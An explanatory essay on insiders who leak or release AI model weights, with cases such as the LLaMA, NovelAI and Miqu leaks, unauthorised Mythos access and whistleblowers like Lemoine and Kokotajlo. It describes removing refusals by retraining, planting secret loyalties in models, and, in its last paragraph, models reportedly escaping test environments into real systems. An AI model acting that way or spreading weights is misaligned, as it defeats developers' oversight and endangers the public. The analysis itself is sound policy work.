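# Insiders who leak or release AI systems on grounds of conscience

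## What insiders can disclose, and how releasing a model differs

An insider at an AI developer is anyone with access the public lacks, whether an employee, a contractor, an outside evaluator, or a researcher or customer given early access. Some insiders come to fear that the organisation will misuse the systems it builds. Most of those who act on that fear tell somebody what they know. A few consider the more drastic step of giving other people the AI model itself. Unlike a disclosure, which gives people information they can judge and act on, a released model gives them the capability that worried the insider.

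Whistleblowing is disclosing information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. A leak is passing confidential material outside the organisation without permission, whatever the motive. An employee who tells the board about a falsified safety test is whistleblowing but not leaking, because the information stays inside the organisation. Sending product plans to a rival is only a leak. Christopher Wylie did both when he described how his former firm, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising at their owners. He did not stop the firm himself but told people who had the power to investigate. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) recounts that he risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements and that a series of federal inquiries followed.

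An unauthorised release makes the model itself available to others without the developer's permission. If the model was secret, the release is also a leak, but a poor disclosure, because a model is not an account of what anyone did.

### What a model consists of

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are useful. To use the weights, a program has to load them, turn a user's text into numbers, run those numbers through the weights and turn the result back into text. For a large model this takes specialised chips, which people can buy or rent. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who obtains the finished weights pays only to run the model.

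As safeguards, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check the inputs and outputs. The trained refusals are part of the weights, while the filters run separately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and can undo the refusals with further training. People have already retrained thousands of published text models to remove their refusals.

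The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its own machines, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a wider range of options, from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services that let customers adapt a model without holding its weights. Next come models with downloadable weights, and then releases that also include the training code and data. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from earlier work, that distinguish downloadable models. Users get wider access, easier customisation, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally, but the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use.

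### Who is inside, and what they fear

Insiders matter more in AI than in many industries because so much happens before the public sees a product, and outsiders cannot object to a model they do not know exists. Companies already use their models internally, sometimes long before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and may have reasons never to release the strongest ones.

People who work on security use the word "insider" in a more negative sense. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) defines the insider threat as employees or contractors with privileged access who might catastrophically misuse, take or alter a model, and lists motives ranging from personal grievance and misguided ideology to espionage. That definition includes a person who publishes weights on grounds of conscience. The person's motive doesn't affect where the file ends up, and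 until someone establishes that motive, the act looks to the laboratory much like a spy's.

Reckless deployment is the fear most in the news. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who see the gap between AI's power and human control of it widening dangerously fast. Surveillance and military use are older worries. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

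Another fear is that a senior leader will use AI to seize power. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count executives among the insiders to guard against. They argue that during a sudden jump in capability, a chief executive might be strongly tempted to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one person's interests in any situation. Internal checks on such a person are weak because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what unaccountable leaders have done. None of these cases involved AI, so the scenario remains an extrapolation from a familiar kind of failure.

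These fears call for different remedies. The fear of reckless deployment supports disclosure but counts against release, which would spread a model the insider already thinks is too dangerous to sell. Releasing a model would not stop an army from using it either. Release would help most, if it helps at all, against a seizure of power, where the worry is that too few people hold the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if developers publish them, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers keep them closed.

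### What an insider can pass on, and to whom

An insider can offer roughly four kinds of material, which differ in what the recipient can do with them and in how much control the developer keeps.

| Material | What the recipient gets | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An account of conduct | The insider's word for what happened | Answer it or correct it |
| Internal documents | Evidence that others can check, along with anything else the pages contain | Dispute the reading, but not recover every copy |
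| Access to a running model | The chance to test the model at first hand | Shut the access off |
| The weights | The model's whole capability | Nothing about copies already made |

An insider can disclose to people within the company, to outside bodies, or to the public. A manager or a board can act at once and keep the information inside the company, but they may be the people under suspicion. A regulator is outside the company and may have legal power to demand more evidence. An outside evaluator has the skill to test a technical claim, but usually works under an agreement about what it may see and publish. A journalist can check a story and withhold harmful details before publishing the rest, but once an insider has published material to everyone, no one can withhold any of it.

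Whistleblowers tend to move outwards along this range. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, as did over 80% of the last reports. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or legal action. Such lists will over-represent people who made the news, and the sample contains only reports that succeeded. The outward shift is probably still real, because the paper cites a separate study that found the same pattern without that bias towards fame.

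People can disagree about whether a conversation counts as a leak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further detail. The public facts don't establish whether he overstepped. The case does show that knowing what kind of recipient an insider spoke to settles little without clear terms on what that recipient may be told.

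### Why published weights are unlike the rest

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have replaced every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies on private machines keep working and their owners can share them.

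Published documents cannot be recalled either, and some, such as a training recipe or a description of an unrepaired security hole, are dangerous for the same reason weights are. The risk depends on what the material enables its holder to do. A memo showing that managers ignored a failed test is useful to people who want to hold the managers to account and of little use to anyone else. Someone who has a model's weights can use the model for any task it can perform, regardless of why the insider released it.

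A release without permission is also likely to be worse prepared than a planned one. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI adversarially retrained versions of it to see how dangerous others could make it, and reported that these versions stayed below the company's high-capability thresholds. A developer planning an open release can also remove hazardous material from the training data or give small groups access first. A model built to stay closed may have had none of this preparation, because its developer was relying on filters and monitoring that are not part of the model file. Researchers have proposed building locks into the weights so that only key-holders could modify a model, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such methods as early-stage.

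How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If a published model can already do nearly everything the leaked one can, the leak adds little harm or benefit. This argument is weaker for frontier models, where an insider's fears are likely to be greatest, and the same report warns that small additions to risk can build up over successive releases. There is also little experience to draw on. Meta's LLaMA leaked beyond its approved researchers in 2023, but it was far weaker than today's models.

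### The engineer and the executive

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory finds signs that colleagues are secretly training its next model to serve one executive. She may be wrong. Researchers sometimes plant hidden behaviour in a model to learn whether anyone can detect it or train it away, and someone outside the project could mistake such an experiment for a plot.

If she tells her manager what she saw and is mistaken, the mistake will probably come to light quickly and cause her some embarrassment. If she is right and the manager is loyal to the executive, she has warned the wrong person. The board is a better choice if it has the authority to remove the executive and is independent enough to do so. In either case the company's secrets stay inside the company, and the main risk is to her own position.

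A regulator could do more with documents than with an insider's word alone. Messages and training plans would show who ordered the work, which is the central question. They would also expose trade secrets and the names of colleagues who may not have known what they were building. The law forbids punishment for some disclosures, depending on their content, their recipient and what the discloser believed, but she could not assume it would protect her. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that many existing protections centre on violations of law, and that an AI company can take a clear risk, against its own safety policy, without breaking the law.

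She might instead want an outside evaluator to have access to the running model. If the laboratory already has an agreement with one, she may not need to break any rules, and the laboratory can end the access at any time. That limits the danger but also gives the executive a way to stop the inquiry. Banerjee and Aarne regard a sophisticated secret loyalty as very hard to detect, so a clean test result would not clear the executive. An evaluator who had also read the training plans would at least know what to look for.

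Going to the press makes sense mainly if the board and the regulator will not act. An account of the scheme, with enough evidence for a reporter to check it, could bring public pressure that the executive cannot control. But competitors and foreign governments would also see the account, and a false accusation would be hard for everyone involved to recover from. Publishing documents that explain how the loyalty works would be unwise, since others could use them to copy it.

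Publishing the weights would reveal less about the executive than any of these. Strangers could examine the model and might find something odd, but the file would not show who gave the order or why. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish openness from transparency, though the two are related. Published weights allow deeper inspection of a model, but a developer can publish them while telling the public little else. The executive would lose only exclusive access, because the laboratory would still have its own copy. Anyone who built on the download could inherit the hidden loyalty along with the model's abilities, and people with worse intentions would have those abilities too. The engineer could not undo the release if the affair then proved to be an authorised experiment, though she could withdraw an accusation.

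## Cases in which model weights got out

There is no publicly documented case of an employee of a leading AI developer releasing a model's weights on grounds of conscience. Such releases or attempts may have gone unrecognized, though, because someone who releases weights anonymously may never explain why, and a company that stops an attempt has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

Weights have got out in other ways. Since 2022 an unknown person has leaked a model that Meta had shared with approved researchers, a hacker has taken one from a small image-generation company, and a customer's employee has posted one belonging to the French developer Mistral. Two organisations that built a model together have quarrelled over which of them could publish it. As far as anyone knows, none of those involved was trying to expose or prevent wrongdoing by the developer, but these cases are still the best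 evidence of what happens once outsiders have the weights.

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters, or weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, industrial laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. Meta argued that few researchers had the resources to train and run such models, and that this held back work on their bias, toxicity and tendency to produce misinformation. Successful applicants could download the weights, so Meta relied on every one of them to keep the files private.

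On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced that it would share its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent pass pieces of it on to each other, so no single company can stop the distribution. Several researchers confirmed to reporters that the files were real. One of the researchers, Matthew Di Ferrante, found that they matched Meta's official copy, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Someone also filed a pull request, a proposed edit that a project's owner can accept or refuse, asking Meta to add the torrent link to its own code page, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* noted. This was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s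 Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

It is still unclear who leaked the model, and nothing is known of the motive. Meta refused to tell The Verge where the files had come from. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped to spread them, did not think a Meta employee was responsible. In an interview transcript that he published under the name shawwn (2023), he said he believed that Meta had approved an applicant who then decided to share the model, and he expected the company to be able to work out who it was. This is a guess, though an informed one, because Presser had looked at the leaked files. If he was right, the leaker was an insider but not an employee.

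Presser's motives are much better documented. He had no privileged access and started from the copy on 4chan. Meta closed one source of the files within two hours of his publicising it, and he put up his own copy the same night. He said he had found the idea too enticing to resist and was gratified that thousands of people had probably got the model through him. He also thought the benefits of spreading such technology would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, and he looked forward to people having an assistant on their laptops that belonged to them rather than to one company. His motives were partly principle and partly the fun of a technical challenge, and he didn't accuse Meta of planning to misuse anything.

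Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. The company also began asking websites to remove copies. In a notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to remove a repository in which Presser distributed a script that downloaded the model from elsewhere. The notice relied on copyright, although people dispute whether copyright covers weights. Meta's agent believed that most of the forks, the copies other users had made of the repository, infringed to the same extent, and GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in the network. Removing the repositories made LLaMA harder to find but left existing copies of the model in place.

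Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thought the leak left the model in the worst possible position. He told CyberScoop that it was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it. Only researchers who respected the licence had to wait for Meta's approval.

People disagreed at the time about how much harm would follow. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study exaggerated claims about AI, replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for a while, but no cases had been documented. LLaMA was also hard to use because it required technical skill and expensive hardware, and Meta had not trained it further to answer questions helpfully, as a chatbot does. Stella Biderman, who directs the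 nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing demands would be the main constraint on using it well.

Those obstacles did not last. Presser had guessed on 6 March that someone would turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within two years. The following week, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version that followed instructions and had cost little to train. Programmers also wrote llama.cpp, free software that runs the model on ordinary computers. One of its contributors, Justine (2023), described in April how a new way of loading the weights had made the program quicker to respond and cheaper for businesses to use.

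It is hard to say how much of this the leak caused. Stanford's researchers were the kind of people Meta had meant to approve, and Justine told new users of llama.cpp to request the weights from Meta. The leak surely enlarged the audience for such tools by letting hobbyists with no chance of approval take part. But the tools might well have appeared anyway, since hundreds or thousands of approved researchers could have written them. Nobody has published how many people used the leaked copy rather than the official one.

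Three months later, on 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their letter is reproduced in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and directed their criticism at the company, writing that Meta should have known that a model released with so few protections would spread widely. As an example of the missing safeguards, they said that LLaMA had complied with a request to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to write. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what checks it had made, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines instead of giving them the weights.

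The letter is more useful as a criticism of Meta's planning than as evidence of damage. The actual uses of LLaMA the senators cited were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the false and troubling answers Alpaca gave before Stanford took it offline. The rest of their case concerned what spammers and criminals might do. They also acknowledged that open models let outsiders find flaws and can keep a few large firms from dominating the field.

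After the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research practices, according to Guzman (2023), *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*. In July 2023 the company released a successor, and Meta's *Llama 2* page offered the weights to individuals, researchers and businesses of all sizes. Meta thus widened access, although Biderman had worried that the leak would damage trust and make companies less willing to share. There is little basis for crediting the leaker with this. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist regarded open models as key to its commercial success, which gave the company a reason to publish with or without a leak.

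### A theft and a customer's leak

An intruder broke into NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images, and took program code and the image model. Both were soon circulating online. Anlatan, the small American company that runs NovelAI, had launched the image generator on 3 October 2022 and had to pause the service soon afterwards because of heavy traffic and a hacking incident, according to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022). The intruder's identity and motive are not publicly known.

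Anlatan had built the model by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, further on anime pictures. The thief therefore released the company's improvements to a model that was already public. Customers were paying for those improvements, and users wanted them. The developer of a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion added a feature that made it work with the stolen model. Stability AI's founder accused him of using stolen code, and moderators banned him from the Stable Diffusion community's chat server. He replied that the code was his own and that NovelAI had used some of his. A Chinese-language community chronicle, novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), records the quarrel. Its entry for 19 October notes that links to various models were going dead and asks readers with spare capacity to provide backups.

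Anlatan was still trying to remove copies at the end of November. In a complaint to GitHub, Anlatan (2022) named one repository and 23 forks that it said linked to its leaked software and copied parts of its code. It said this was the second time it had caught the same user. The company never recovered the leaked copies, but some time later it published the weights of its first image model itself. NovelAI described it as the company's oldest anime model and allowed research and personal use. By then NovelAI had newer models to sell, so the old one had lost most of its commercial value.

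On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on at least one test. Some suspected a publicity stunt by Mistral, which was known for releasing models without announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked one of the company's models, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*.

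The customer had received a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on smaller machines. Mistral had trained the model months earlier, starting from Meta's Llama 2, for a few selected customers to use. It was old by the company's standards, but The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it did better in some tests than Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model.

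Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. He left a note on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". In the discussion below it, *Might consider attribution*, some users asked him to publish the full-precision version too, since the model had already leaked. One user replied angrily that the model was stolen and that Mistral might have held it back because of faults unknown outside the company. By then, other users had converted the leaked copy back into a format suitable for further training.

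Among the cases in which someone has identified a source, Miqu comes closest to an insider's release, since the leaker was an employee with legitimate access. But the employee worked for a customer of Mistral, which developed the model, and the only account of the motive comes from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who called the employee "over-enthusiastic". He may have been right, but he also had an interest in making the leak sound harmless.

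### Stable Diffusion and the question of who may publish

Stable Diffusion's developers planned to give the model to researchers first and to everyone soon afterwards. According to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, the model reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release date, and users there made fake pornographic images of celebrities with it. The entry is dated 17 August 2022, five days before the public release. This harm to real people is more concrete than anything the senators could cite about LLaMA. However, the leak brought it forward by a few days at most, because the official release made the same abuse possible for anyone.

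In October, Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video, published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face while Stability AI was holding them back. The model was a joint project. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the University of Munich with leading the project, supported by Stability AI's own team and others. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the weights down as a leak of its intellectual property. Runway answered that it and the university had created the model and that Stability AI had provided the computing power. Stability AI withdrew the request, and the weights stayed up.

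Runway published under its own name and believed it had the right to do so, whereas the other cases involve someone who plainly lacked permission. In Runway's case, the collaborators disagreed about whose permission was needed, and the one that wanted to wait gave in within about a day. An employee who released a model could not claim the same right, because a laboratory's staff do not usually own what they build.

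### Using Mythos without holding it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their systems first. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private Discord chat group were already using the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group combined the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, with what it knew of the company's practices from an earlier leak.

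An unknown group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos without permission and had been using it since, though not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg checked the claim by watching a live demonstration and looking at screenshots from a member of the group, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

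Nobody reported that the weights of Mythos had left the company's control, although the headline in Fortune said that the group had "leaked" the model. The members were sending requests to a model running on somebody else's machines. Such access is worrying with a model of this kind, but whoever ran the machines could still end it.

Both incidents began when a developer shared its model with people outside the company. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies could probably use Mythos, and that somebody was bound to leak it. He also inferred that China must already have breached it, but the fact that a few hobbyists got in does not show that. His first point is sound and applies equally to LLaMA's approved researchers and Mistral's early customers. A developer that shares a model with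 outsiders relies on people it did not hire and may never have met, though it can choose whether to give them the weights or only a connection to the running model.

### The student who decided against it

Among these cases, Connor Leahy came closest to releasing model weights on grounds of conscience, but he did not release them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, and at first published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained his own model from OpenAI's published description and announced in June that he would put the weights online. He thought the danger was manageable and that the public would be better prepared if it could see what such models did.

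He then talked to people at OpenAI and elsewhere who disagreed, and changed his mind. He was worried about precedent, though he remained unconvinced that GPT-2 was very dangerous. He expected that sooner or later a laboratory would hold back a model that really was dangerous, and would need other people to respect that decision. If outsiders made a habit of overriding such decisions, laboratories would have less reason to be careful. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

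Leahy was not an insider. He owed OpenAI no confidentiality, had taken nothing from it, and could have published his weights without breaking any promise. His case is useful because he announced his plan before acting on it, which gave other people a chance to argue with him that the person who posted LLaMA never gave. Leahy did not oppose publication in general. The following year he co-founded EleutherAI, which trains language models and publishes their weights.

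### How far the cases carry over

The cases support the expectation that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. Meta and Anlatan both tried to contain their models with takedown requests, but the copies did not disappear. Containment was still difficult in 2026, when Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, and had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other languages, which kept it available. Nobody can rewrite a trained model's weights in that way, but people can retrain the model and share the altered version.

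The amount of harm is much harder to predict. The early leak of Stable Diffusion led to abuse within days, while the documented harm from LLaMA in its first months was slight. In most cases the public either had something similar already or got it soon afterwards. NovelAI's model was an improved Stable Diffusion, Mistral's was a retrained Llama 2, and Meta replaced LLaMA within five months. A frontier model withheld because of its hacking ability might have no public equivalent, so the mild outcomes of 2022 to 2024 are poor evidence of how much harm releasing one would do.

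The known leaks also provide no evidence on whether a release restrains the developer, beyond the fact that every developer kept the use of its own model and went on to build better ones. For an insider who fears what a particular executive will do with a particular system, that restraint is the result that matters most. Di Ferrante told The Verge that open models help to prevent a monopoly, but he was defending open models in general and did not claim that the leak had stopped Meta from abusing LLaMA.

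Developers may also be less lenient in other cases. Mensch could joke about attribution because his company had moved on from the model and had built its reputation on publishing others. A laboratory that believed a released model could help someone attack a hospital would be unlikely to respond so mildly.

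## AI insiders who went public, and what followed

Several insiders have told the public what they saw or feared at an AI company, but none is known to have released a model. Blake Lemoine published transcripts of a chatbot. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a contract, which led to its terms becoming public. Jacob Coxon, who reached by far the largest audience, disclosed little beyond his own opinion.

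### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, to see whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that the system was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. In April 2022 he made his case to Google executives in a document with excerpts from his conversations with LaMDA. Two senior people looked into the claim and rejected it.

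Lemoine then went outside the company, inviting a lawyer to represent LaMDA and speaking to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. In early June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. The Washington Post published his story on 11 June, and he posted an edited transcript online the same day. Google said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. It dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" and saying he had persistently violated its data security rules.

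The transcript let outsiders judge Lemoine's claim, and most of the researchers who commented rejected it. A program trained on human writing can produce sentences about loneliness or the fear of being switched off whether or not it feels anything, so LaMDA's fluent answers to leading questions could not prove that it was sentient. Lemoine had also combined several sessions and edited some of his own questions, though he said he had not changed LaMDA's answers.

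Few people doubted that Lemoine was sincere. He had proper access, went to his managers first and acted on conscience, but most experts thought he was wrong. He lost his job over the mistake, but it did little harm to anyone else, because people could read his evidence and disagree with it, and nothing he published allowed them to run LaMDA.

### Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Departing employees who refused to sign stood to lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already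 earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, with his signature on them, that gave OpenAI broad powers to do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and began releasing former employees from their promises. Few AI insiders have obtained such a clear result. It helped that readers could understand the contract without technical knowledge, and that OpenAI could fix the problem without changing how it built its models.

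Kokotajlo's other complaints are harder to check. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready to handle it. He described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was fit to publish. His worries began before the board fired Altman in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. These complaints are one former employee's impressions, and he was guessing that colleagues who had also resigned felt the same way. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

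On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), the signatories make their core argument that AI companies know much that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work. They say the companies have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they argue, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from doing so.

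The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
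3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise these concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle by dropping its clause. The fourth is the contentious one because it would cover some leaks. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public.

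The four principles do not specify who decides that a process has failed. If each employee decides, a company can never be sure that its confidentiality rules will hold, but if the company decides, the fourth principle protects nobody. An independent body could decide instead, so much depends on the second principle. None of the principles mentions releasing a model.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that staff already had an anonymous hotline. The journalist Casey Newton was sceptical about what the signatories had revealed, as the headline of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests. He saw the letter as part of a pattern he had watched at other technology companies. In this pattern, executives support a safety team for a while, then lose interest as commercial incentives take over, and some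 of its members speak out. The company then breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. His earlier examples were Frances Haugen at Meta and Timnit Gebru at Google.

The letter described no particular incident, so a reader could not use it to check whether OpenAI fitted that pattern. But its signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving particulars, so the lack of detail does not show whether they had nothing specific to report or were afraid to speak.

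### An anonymous account from Huawei

In mid-2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Within days an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a statistical comparison on GitHub. The group found a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in Pangu's weights and those in a Qwen model from Alibaba, and argued that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying it had not developed Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it reused.

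Someone who claimed to work at the lab then posted a long account in Chinese, also on GitHub. The writer alleged that one team had repeatedly taken competitors' models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, altered them and presented them as Huawei's own work. The writer also said that colleagues who were training models from scratch got less credit and that many of them left. The allegation was about dishonesty and had little to do with dangerous AI. As with other anonymous insiders, withholding a name protected the writer but made the story much harder to confirm.

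The technical detail persuaded some readers that the writer had worked on Pangu. Nobody has publicly confirmed the writer's identity, and there is no public record of an outside investigation. Huawei's earlier denial addressed HonestAGI's comparison, which others disputed on technical grounds, and could not settle what had happened between the teams.

Outsiders could make the comparison only because Huawei had published the weights. Allegations about who had copied what, and which managers had allowed it, had to come from an insider.

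### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

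Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems. In a CBS News interview, he compared AI development to *Terminator* and other science fiction films (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026).

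Coxon didn't need to reveal a secret to make this argument, which many people had already made from public information. His version carried weight because he had worked at both companies and was giving up a career to say it. That is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but it gives readers nothing to check. Even if he is right about the race between the companies, he could be wrong about how it will end.

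The most informative response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that an AI far more capable than people does what people intend. Hubinger was well placed to know whether the company had such a plan, so that statement is closer to fact than his estimate of the risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon.

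Politicians responded quickly to the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders sided with Coxon and promised a bill to halt AI development and outlaw superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. New York's city council was also considering a package of AI bills, and its speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

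It is hard to know how much of this attention Coxon caused. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems, so legislators already had a reason to act. Still, a public hearing is a substantial result for someone who disclosed no documents and, as far as anyone has said, broke no confidence.

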